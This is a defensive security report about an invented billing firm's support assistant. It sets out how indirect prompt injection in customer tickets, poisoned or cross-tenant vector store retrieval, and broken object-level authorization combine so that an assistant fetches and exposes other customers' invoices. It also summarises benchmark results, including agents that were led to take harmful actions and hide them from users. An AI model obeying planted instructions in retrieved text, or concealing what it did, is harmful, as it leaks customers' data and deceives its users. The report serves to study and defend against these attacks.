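# Attack paths that combine prompt injection, vector store weaknesses and broken object-level authorization

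## The OWASP lists and the application under attack

Many companies now run AI assistants that look up documents before they answer and can act on other computer systems. These assistants are built on a large language model (LLM), a program that reads and writes text. The company gives the model a store of documents to draw on and a set of functions to run. An attacker who gets text into the document store may be able to steer the model and, through it, reach records that the attacker could never open directly. This is an attack path, a sequence of weaknesses in which exploiting each one gives the attacker what they need to exploit the next.

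The attack path examined here combines three weaknesses. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the application's. Weaknesses in the vector store, the database that finds relevant passages for the model, can let that text reach the model or leak what the store holds. Broken object-level authorization (BOLA) is a fault in an application programming interface (API), through which one program requests data or actions from another. An API with this fault returns or changes a record without checking that the requester has a right to it. Security specialists know all three weaknesses well, but mostly from separate documents, the most widely used of which come from a single publisher.

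### OWASP and its Top 10 lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its annual impact report gives its mission as "No more insecure software" (OWASP, 2025). The guidance is not legally binding, but according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI agents, auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline, so a software supplier may well find OWASP's categories in a customer's security questionnaire.

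The Top 10 lists are the best known of these documents. OWASP has kept one for web applications since 2003 and later added others for narrower kinds of software. Each entry is a broad category rather than a specific flaw, as SC Media notes of the API list. Developers use the lists to decide what to fix first, and testers use them to decide what to look for.

The general list, for web applications, reached its eighth edition in 2025. Broken Access Control, the failure to stop people from seeing or doing what they have no right to, is first. Injection is fifth, but in the older sense of attacks that smuggle commands into a database query or scripts into a web page. Prompt injection is on a different list. In test data from more than 2.8 million applications, OWASP (2025) found that, on average, 3.73% of those tested had at least one of the 40 types of weakness in the access control category.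 OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from the data and the other two from a survey of practitioners, because a weakness shows up in test data only after somebody has worked out how to test for it on a large scale, which can take years. The ten categories cover 248 types of weakness, and OWASP concedes that it is "basically impossible to create ten categories without some level of overlap".

In 2019, OWASP started a separate list for APIs, which give other programs direct access to an application's data and functions. OWASP says on the project's page that many APIs never go through rigorous security testing. BOLA is the first entry (API1:2023) in the current edition, which dates from June 2023. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* quotes the release notes as saying that this edition "does not replace other Top 10s". The 2023 edition appears to be the latest, which makes the list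 older than most of the assistants that now call APIs. Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* describes the list as most recently published in that year, and *Issue 284* of the APIsecurity.io newsletter, which came out after the general list of 2025, describes the next release as still to come.

OWASP's GenAI Security Project publishes two further lists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications first appeared in 2023, and OWASP (2026) dates the current edition August 3, 2026. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers systems in which a model plans and carries out steps with little supervision. Its first edition has 2026 in its title, but OWASP published it on December 9, 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists entries including ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack and ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning,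 and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* also lists ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation and ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse.

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP's LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and its agentic list applies once the model is an actor, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. Many products fit both descriptions, such as a support assistant that mostly answers questions but can also send a message. OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases.

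### The 2026 numbering

The order of the LLM list changed a good deal between 2025 and 2026. Only the top two entries kept their places.

| 2026 identifier | Name | Identifier in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | LLM01 |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | LLM06 |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | LLM03 |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 |
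| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 |
| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05 |

Four of these entries bear directly on the attack path. LLM01 covers any input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend, whether from a user or from a document that the model reads. LLM09 covers the components that select those documents. LLM03, Excessive Agency, covers the damage a misled model can do because its developers gave it more functions, permissions or freedom to act than the job requires. LLM10 covers applications that pass the model's output to a browser, a database or another program without checking it first. The 2026 text also covers programs that automatically fetch images or other outside resources mentioned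 in the model's output, since an attacker can use such a fetch to send data out.

An OWASP identifier without a year can mislead. LLM08 meant Excessive Agency in 2023 and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in 2025, and it now means Hidden Context Exposure. Articles written for the 2025 edition, such as FireTail's *LLM08* (2025) on vector weaknesses, still circulate with numbers that were correct at publication.

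Some other articles get the 2026 order wrong. The table in Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* departs from OWASP's order from LLM04 onward. It puts output handling at LLM06 and vector weaknesses at LLM07, although in the article's text output handling drops to tenth. ReversingLabs appears to swap the sixth and seventh entries. The order given above is from an SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, and Respan, Invicti and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* give the same order. Anyone putting these numbers in a contract or an audit should still take them from OWASP's own document and include the year.

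### How OWASP made the ranking

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI-related harms. It built automated classifiers to assign each record to a category, and 6,639 records (about 86%) had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote makes up three quarters of the final ranking, and the incident data makes up the rest. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this split so that one noisy year of data could not overturn the field's collective judgment, but the data could still move an entry by a tier when it differed greatly from the vote.

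Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would have fallen out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the project's explanation that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may well be true, but the low count doesn't prove it, because the count would also be low if most attacks went unnoticed or unreported. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in software that many organizations install, so an assistant that one company built for its own staff will seldom appear in them. The incident record is therefore probably thinnest for the kind of application discussed here.

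Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, with few votes and many incidents. In OWASP's September press release (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sponsors the project, says expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly" on Excessive Agency. Its third place is therefore one of the better supported positions on the list.

The ranks are of limited use to a team reviewing a single system because they reflect how much a category matters across all sorts of LLM applications, many of which have no vector store. If an application feeds customers' own messages to its model, the ninth entry may deserve as much attention as the first. The LLM list also does not cover everything such a review needs. An appendix maps its ten entries to nine other frameworks, but the nine that Invicti names do not include the API Security Top 10.

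### A billing firm and its assistant

The example throughout this report is an invented firm that sells billing software to 4,000 companies. Each company is a tenant, the security term for one of several customer organizations that share a system. Customers log in to a web portal to view their invoices and file support tickets. They cannot access the firm's internal assistant, which is a tool for the support staff. Each support worker is assigned 40 customers, so the support team has 100 people if no customer has two workers.

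The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looks up relevant text, in this case support tickets, and adds it to the model's prompt before the model answers. Tickets from all 4,000 customers share one vector store, and every search covers the whole store. The firm set it up this way because a worker who faces an odd error message often wants to know how a colleague solved the same problem for another customer.

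The assistant also has two tools. `get_invoice(invoice_id)` fetches an invoice from the firm's billing API. `reply_to_ticket(ticket_id, text)` posts a reply on the portal, where the customer who filed the ticket can read it. The assistant reaches the billing API through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. The firm gave this account read access to every invoice because any of the hundred workers might ask about any of their customers, and one account with broad access was simpler than a hundred narrow ones. A worker responsible for 1% of the customers can therefore query a program that can read every customer's invoices.

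Customers reach the same billing API through the portal. When a customer opens an invoice, the API compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer and refuses the request if they differ. A tester who logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoice gets an error every time.

### One request, from ticket to answer

Suppose a customer notices that its March invoice is higher than February's. It files ticket 7731 to ask why and includes the invoice number, 20418.

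Before any support worker opens the ticket, a program copies its text into the assistant's document store, a step known as ingestion. The program splits the text into chunks, which are passages stored and retrieved as single units, and labels each chunk with the ticket number and the customer's name. A ticket of a few sentences yields one chunk, while a long manual might yield hundreds. Nobody at the firm reads or approves the text at this stage, and the customer's words enter the store exactly as typed.

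Next, an embedding model converts the chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A modern embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers. Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases* names Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT as popular embedding methods for text. The vector store saves the embedding with the chunk and its labels.

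Some time later the support worker for this customer asks the assistant why the March bill on ticket 7731 went up. The application runs the question through the same embedding model and hands the result to the vector store, which looks for the stored embeddings closest to it. This is retrieval. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

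where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which for texts means roughly that they have nothing to do with each other.

In a toy example with three numbers per embedding, the question is (0.8, 0.6, 0), ticket 7731 is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a ticket about a forgotten password is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The question and ticket 7731 score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The question and the password ticket score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The vector store sorts the chunks by score and returns the best few. In this example it returns five, which are ticket 7731 and four tickets in which other customers asked about a bill that had gone up. The score depends only on how similar the texts are, not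 on who wrote a chunk or whether it is true. The customer's name on the label would matter only if the firm had set the store to filter by it.

The application then combines the firm's standing instructions, a description of the two tools, the five chunks and the worker's question into one long prompt. The model receives this prompt as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers often put headings or markers around the retrieved chunks, which helps the model tell the parts apart but does not force it to treat them differently. As Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, "instructions and data share one channel". Language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query, which solved the corresponding problem in database software by delivering the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a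 command.

To answer the question, the model needs the invoice, but it has no connection of its own to the billing API. Instead, it can write a tool call, which is a request that the application run a function with arguments the model has written. The model finds the number 20418 in the ticket and writes `get_invoice(20418)`. Ordinary program code in the application recognizes the call and, in this firm, runs the function immediately without requiring anyone to confirm. The argument is an unusual input for a billing system because a customer typed the number and a language model picked it out and copied it.

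The function sends its request to the billing API with the service account's credentials. That account has permission to read every invoice, so the API returns invoice 20418, with the customer's name and address, the individual charges and the total. The request contains the invoice number and the identity of the service account, but not the identity of the worker who asked the question or the customer who filed the ticket.

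The application appends the API's response to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the model writes back to the worker that the customer added two users on March 3. The worker asks the assistant to tell the customer. The model writes a second tool call, `reply_to_ticket`, with the ticket number 7731 and a short explanation that quotes the charges, and the application posts the reply on the portal. The reply moves details from an invoice out of the firm's internal systems and onto a page that an outsider can read. This does no harm here because the invoice and the ticket belong to the same customer, but the application did not check that they did.

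## What prompt injection gives an attacker

The customer who filed ticket 7731 asked about a bill, but another customer could file a ticket containing instructions for the assistant. The firm's software would store that ticket in the same way and might later place it in a prompt. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in a ticket, email, web page, tool result or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the assistant. The billing firm's customers cannot open the assistant, so an outsider can use only the indirect route.

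OWASP's definition of prompt injection does not require an attacker, because it also covers input from legitimate users, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The 2026 entry is broader than the previous one and, according to Invicti, now includes instructions inside images, audio and video. Invicti adds that an injection in an assistant's persistent memory affects every later session that reads from it.

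### One stream of tokens

Language models lack the parameterized query, which protects databases against SQL injection. Suppose the billing firm's portal has a box where customers search for an invoice by its reference. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the customer types into a database command. The database then interprets the whole string, so a customer who knows SQL, the language of most such commands, can type something that becomes part of the command.

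With a parameterized query, the program instead sends the command with a placeholder for the invoice reference. The database parses the command before filling in the customer's text, so the text can't change the command's structure. If a customer types a command into the box, the database searches for an invoice with that text as its reference.

A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, and a sentence in a ticket enters that computation in the same way as a sentence in the firm's instructions. There is no earlier stage that fixes the command before the data is processed. Developers train models to prioritize the application's instructions over the user's, and both over retrieved documents. This makes models less likely to obey malicious instructions in a ticket, but the priority order is a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that makes it fail.

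The developer also cannot tell the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because tickets are full of legitimate requests and a worker may well ask the assistant to do what the customer wants. The model has to use text that the attacker helped write to judge which requests to follow.

Steve Wilson, the founder of OWASP's GenAI project, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now commonly considered unavoidable, though when OWASP's LLM list began it seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers can largely avoid with enough care. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calls prevention "impossible in the general case" but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. A reader replied under the post that the paper behind this claim concerns jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted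 and untrusted tokens apart. The reader may be right about future models, but also found it plausible that current ones will always be open to some confusion.

### Problems that resemble injection

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often use the terms interchangeably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around the model's refusal training and obtain harmful assistance. A user might try to get help with a weapon, for example. An injected ticket can contain instructions for ordinary tasks. The billing assistant fetches invoices and posts replies every day, and the harm lies in whose invoice it fetches and who reads the reply. A model that refuses every dangerous question may therefore still be easy to inject.

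Improper output handling is a fault in the code that receives the model's output. If the portal displayed the assistant's replies without neutralizing any web code in them, a script in a reply would run in the customer's browser. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write that script, but the portal would have the fault even without an attack, and its developers could fix it without changing the model.

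A support worker might also just ask the assistant for an invoice that belongs to a colleague's customer. The model calls `get_invoice` and the billing API returns the invoice, but nothing checks whether the worker is authorized to read it. A test for prompt injection would not catch this flaw, because the model followed its user's request, as its developers intended.

### What a successful injection yields

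An injection can change only the text a language model produces. Some of that text goes to a reader, and the rest becomes tool calls. An attacker who injects the billing assistant can influence what it tells the worker, whether it calls `get_invoice` or `reply_to_ticket`, and which invoice number, ticket number and message it fills in. In the ordinary request, the model copied the number 20418 from the ticket, but after an injection it might write any other number, and the function would pass it on in the same way.

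Prompt injection lets the attacker do, at most, what the application can already do. The assistant has no tool for issuing refunds, so if the model wrote a call to one, the application would have no function to run. If the billing API denied the application access to an invoice, a hijacked model couldn't retrieve it either. The injection also doesn't reveal the service account's credentials, because the function adds them to the request without passing them to the model.

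The damage depends on what the application can already reach. An assistant without tools or private documents can give a misleading answer, but the billing assistant can also read the invoices of 4,000 companies and write to pages that customers see. The security company Wiz writes in *OWASP LLM top 10* (2026), "The tool permissions decide how far they go." Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a developer cannot guarantee what a model will do, but can set exact limits on what it may do once somebody has fooled it.

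The attacker also has less control over the model than an ordinary user does. An attacker who files a ticket writes it in advance, without seeing the worker's question or the rest of the prompt. The model may ignore the instructions, follow only some of them or get a number wrong. Researchers can measure how often it complies.

### How often injections succeed

The most detailed public measurement comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios. In each, an agent (a model that acts through tools) has an ordinary task, and the attacker can insert text into one email, file, web page or tool result. Eighteen scenarios involve tools like those used in shops, clinics and banks,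 15 involve programming, and in eight the agent operates a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

For most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judge assessed whether the agent's final answer concealed that action. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. Attacks on tool-using agents, the type closest to the billing assistant, succeeded 4.82% of the time, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for programming.

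Requiring concealment lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and about half of those cases also passed the concealment check. An attacker stealing invoices would prefer to stay hidden but doesn't need to. But the attackers in the test could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, whereas a customer who files a ticket knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent.

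Newer models resist prompt injection better. Several developers now use a benchmark that Gray Swan built from successful attacks in its competitions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from Reflection, lists the benchmark among the outside evaluations done before release. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Source |
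|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with quite different results, so the two sources probably used different sets of attacks or different settings. OpenAI's figures are based on 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026. The table doesn't establish that Astra is four times as easy to inject as Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

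Even the order of the models depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol and 2.94% on its sibling Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Luna was much weaker than Sol. The same article puts Sol's failure rate on direct attacks at about 0.05%, but the indirect rate is the relevant one for a firm whose attackers can only file tickets.

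The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the environment in which the model runs. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company cannot assume that a published rate applies to its own assistant, which has different tools and reads different documents.

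### Why a low rate still matters

On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so about one in 480 succeeded. An attacker can keep trying, changing the wording each time, until one attempt works. That makes this failure rate less reassuring than it would be for most software faults, since an ordinary user rarely hits the same rare fault twice.

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

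1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.2%, this gives 3.0% for 15 attempts and 63% for 500. The measured rate for Opus 5 at 15 attempts was lower, at 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula gives 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The gap is probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If nine in ten scenarios resist every attack and attacks on the tenth succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 0.2% per attempt, but the chance of a success levels off at 10% however many attempts the attacker makes. The Opus 4.6 results are consistent with this explanation. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula makes success within 200 attempts almost certain, but the measured rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's safeguards.

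So the formula overstates the danger for a typical application and understates it for a weak one, and the firm doesn't know in advance which it has. In the competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants made some 12,000 attempts and found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

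Attackers can also try many times. A customer can file several tickets, and each stored ticket has another chance to work whenever a worker's question retrieves it. Attackers can also practise on other models first. Of the 44 attacks in the benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models, although attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Attacks can be automated as well. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it on GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition's scenarios. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. Success rates from human competitions may therefore be too low for an attacker with a good model and time to keep trying.

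In one case, however, 6,000 attempts to inject an AI assistant all failed. Commenting on it in June, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) credited developers' training with making such attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Statistics support his caution. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about one in 2,000. A lower rate would still be possible, and we can infer little from the failures about an attacker with better methods.

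Until recently, buyers could seldom see how much the risk from prompt injection grew when an attacker kept trying. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from around May 2026, and only Anthropic's included results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's September report on Astra includes results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

### The gap between the vote and the incident record

Practitioners ranked injection first despite its few recorded incidents, and OWASP attributes the low count to good defenses, a "defense effect". Test results only partly support this explanation. The list came out a month before Astra, so the incidents involved weaker models. In a 2025 Gray Swan challenge, 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents produced 62,000 breaches, about 3.4%, according to the company's Croft. All 13 models in the later competition failed at least sometimes. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs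 that attackers improve their techniques faster than models learn to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that good defenses explain the low count. Protection outside the model could still be part of the explanation. If a company gives its assistant few permissions, an injection may succeed without doing harm, and nobody will report it.

Under-reporting is at least as plausible. Most successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the answer that the user would read. Tool-call logs might show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. By contrast, anyone who knows the facts can spot a false statement in a model's answer. That difference alone would raise misinformation's share of an incident count and lower injection's, whatever their true frequencies.

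The way OWASP sorted the incidents may matter even more. If an injected ticket makes the billing assistant send one customer's invoice to another, the person who reports it will probably describe a leak, and a classifier may file the report under Sensitive Information Disclosure or Excessive Agency. Wiz describes EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in a Microsoft assistant, as an injection whose result belongs under disclosure. Both categories rank high in the vote and the incident data, as they would if many injections were filed under them. They would also rank high if most leaks had nothing to do with injection, so the rankings fit this explanation but don't prove it.

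Or the voters may overrate the risk. The security company Mend.io argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that practitioners are attuned to threats from attackers, while the most damaging failures on record involve no attacker, only a wrong answer that another system acted on. Willison's 6,000 failures also suggest that voters overrate the risk, as does the modest evidence of real attacks. Wiz mentions that researchers at Forcepoint catalogued ten injection texts in the wild in April 2026, which shows that people are trying but not that they often succeed. However, a count of incidents gives a nuisance the same weight as the theft of a customer database, and voters may reasonably have had severity in mind.

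The easiest of these explanations to check is that incidents were sorted by consequence. Someone could reread a sample of the records filed under disclosure and excessive agency and note how each incident began. If many began with hostile text in a document or message, the low count for injection is largely a result of how the incidents were categorized. If few did, there is a much stronger case that practitioners overrate injection, at least for the incidents that people notice and report.

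## How weaknesses in a vector store deliver hostile text and leak data

A hostile ticket can influence the billing assistant only after the application puts it in a prompt, and the vector store selects what goes there. The store also holds tickets from all 4,000 customers, so a fault in it can expose one customer's data to another even without prompt injection.

OWASP covers both hostile text and data leaks in a single entry, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry describes five risks, four of which are security failures. According to Invicti, its scope did not change in the 2026 edition.

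| Failure | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | A way to get text into the store | Influence over answers and tool calls in other people's sessions |
| Retrieval across tenants | A search that covers other customers' texts | Passages from those texts |
| Unauthorized access to the store | A stolen credential or a badly set permission | Stored passages and embeddings, and sometimes the power to add text |
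| Embedding inversion | Copies of embeddings and, usually, access to the model that made them | An approximate or exact copy of the original text |

The fifth risk is a change in the model's manner, as in OWASP's example of an assistant that becomes less sympathetic to a student worried about debt. This risk involves no attacker and is not part of the attack path.

### How a planted text reaches the prompt

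Suppose a support worker is helping customer A and asks the assistant how to correct the tax rate on an invoice. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have only two numbers. The question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and the store holds three texts.

| Text | Owner | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket planted by an attacker | Customer B | (0.64, 0.77) | 0.999 |
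| Help article on tax rates | The firm, for all customers | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Ticket about a forgotten password | Customer A | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

For the planted ticket, the sum of products is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.77 = 1.000. The question has length 1 and the ticket about 1.001, so their similarity is roughly 0.999. If the store returns the best two texts, the model reads the planted ticket and the help article. The article is more useful, but its author wrote it to explain tax rates, while the attacker wrote the ticket to resemble the question.

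*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a planted text to work. The search must return it (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to the answer the attacker wants (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would score very high but contain no answer, and a persuasive false passage might rank below honest ones. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two pieces, one that resembles the question and one that makes the false answer plausible.

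In the harder of the two settings that Zou and colleagues tested, the attacker cannot see the stored texts or query the retriever or the language model. Their experiment, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, used 100 factual questions and a store of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. With five planted texts per question, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The rates for two other collections of questions and texts were 99% and 91%. Zou and colleagues also tried simpler texts on the first collection, and the results show why an attacker needs both pieces.

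| What the attacker plants | Planted share of the texts retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and a false passage | 96% | 97% |

The size of the store gave little protection, because a planted text only has to outscore the few texts closest to the question. But the experiment favored the attacker, who planted five texts per question, the same number the system retrieved. Nearly everything the model read was therefore false, so it is not surprising that it repeated the false account. A support worker's search would more often return one planted ticket among several genuine ones.

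### Poisoning under more realistic conditions

Poisoning attacks succeed much less often when the store also holds many correct texts on the same subject. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on standard question sets and on versions with extra correct texts in the store. With the extra texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate on the same Wikipedia questions fell from 62% to 11%. The rate for one version of an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), designed to work with a single planted text per question, fell less, from 88% to 50%. The billing firm has this protection for common complaints, which hundreds of legitimate tickets may describe, but not for a rare error message that appears in only one or two.

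Real systems also split documents into chunks, and users phrase questions in their own way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that both weaken older attacks. A chunk boundary can cut a planted passage in half, and rephrasing the question lowered the older attacks' success by a further 40–50%. Hu and colleagues then trained a small model to write passages that still work under these conditions. On questions about Harry Potter, one planted passage of about 31 words produced the attacker's answer 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best older attack. Rephrasing lowered the new attack's success by only 7%. Chunking would not protect the billing firm, since a short ticket fits in one chunk.

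Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question with each candidate text and reorders the candidates. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested two rerankers trained only on harmless text from the same field. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8% with one and 31.6% with the other, while the success rate of planted instructions fell from 67.2% to below 5%. An attacker who writes with the reranker in mind can raise the success rate again, even with a single planted document, but the strongest version of that attack requires a copy of the reranker. Hu and colleagues' attack still succeeded 78% of the time against an off-the-shelf reranker.

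In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced seven attacks through a complete product-search system to see where they failed. Each attack altered a product's description to make the model recommend the product. The search stage dropped about a fifth of the altered descriptions. A fixed instruction telling the model to abandon its task succeeded 14.7% of the time. The best attack used text that another language model had refined over several rounds, and it succeeded 53.5% of the time.

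Most of that gap arose before the recommending model had read anything. The fixed instruction reached the model's prompt in 20.5% of cases and the refined text in 67.5%. The instruction failed mainly because it made the description less similar to the customer's query. Once in the prompt, the two were almost equally effective, with success rates of about 72% for the fixed instruction and 79% for the refined text (success divided by exposure). Yin and colleagues chose a small model known to be easy to attack, and a stronger one would probably lower these two rates.

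Tests on larger models suggest that the choice of model can reduce attack success but doesn't prevent it. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), attack success ranged from 7 of 15 scenarios (46.7%) on GPT-5.3 to 14 of 15 (93.3%) on Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios per model are enough to separate the extremes but not to rank the models in between. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports high success on several models, including a version of Grok 4, when only two of ten retrieved texts are hostile.

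It is unclear how much recent progress against prompt injection will help here. Developers train models to ignore commands in documents, but a false statement contains no command, and an assistant that looks things up is supposed to rely on what it finds.

In most of these experiments, the attacker has to anticipate a stranger's question. An attacker who is a customer of the billing firm has an easier task, because filing a ticket gives a support worker a reason to ask about it, and the system will almost certainly retrieve the ticket in that session. To reach workers who serve other customers, the attacker still has to choose a subject those workers will ask about, such as a higher bill.

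### Retrieval across tenants

A shared store can leak data even if it contains no hostile text. Because the similarity score doesn't depend on who owns a document, a search for one customer can return another customer's document. An attacker who can search the store can cause such a leak on purpose. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a tenant who words a query so that its embedding is close to that of another tenant's data.

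Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured leakage between tenants in a store of 300 documents split among three invented tenants: finance, engineering and legal. They searched as a member of one tenant for documents that belonged to another. Without an access check, between 98% and 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage. The test design made a high rate almost certain, since the queries asked for exactly what the other tenants had. When the system checked permissions during retrieval, nothing leaked. The 90 prompt injections they tried also failed, because the forbidden passages never reached the model.

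The usual check is a tenant filter, which compares the label on each chunk with the customer the worker is serving. It can run before or after the similarity search. In the tax example, a filter that runs first excludes customer B's planted ticket and leaves two candidates for customer A, the help article and the password ticket. The store then scores and returns both.

If the filter runs after the search, the search covers all three texts and picks the planted ticket and the help article. The filter then discards the planted ticket, so the model receives one text instead of two. It does not receive the password ticket, which customer A was entitled to. Nothing is lost in this case because the password ticket was irrelevant, but in a large store the filter can discard nearly every result.

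*flexvec* (2026) describes a search of 240,000 chunks, of which 3,961 were of the right type. The system took the 200 closest chunks and then applied the filter, which left one. In Arceo and Narsing's tests of filtering after the search, the system found all the relevant texts in a store of 100 chunks, 10% of them in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. The billing firm's average customer owns one in 4,000 tickets. If similarity had nothing to do with ownership, 200 candidates would include an average of 0.05 tickets belonging to that customer, so most searches would find none. A question about a customer's own problem will find more, but the firm could not rely on that.

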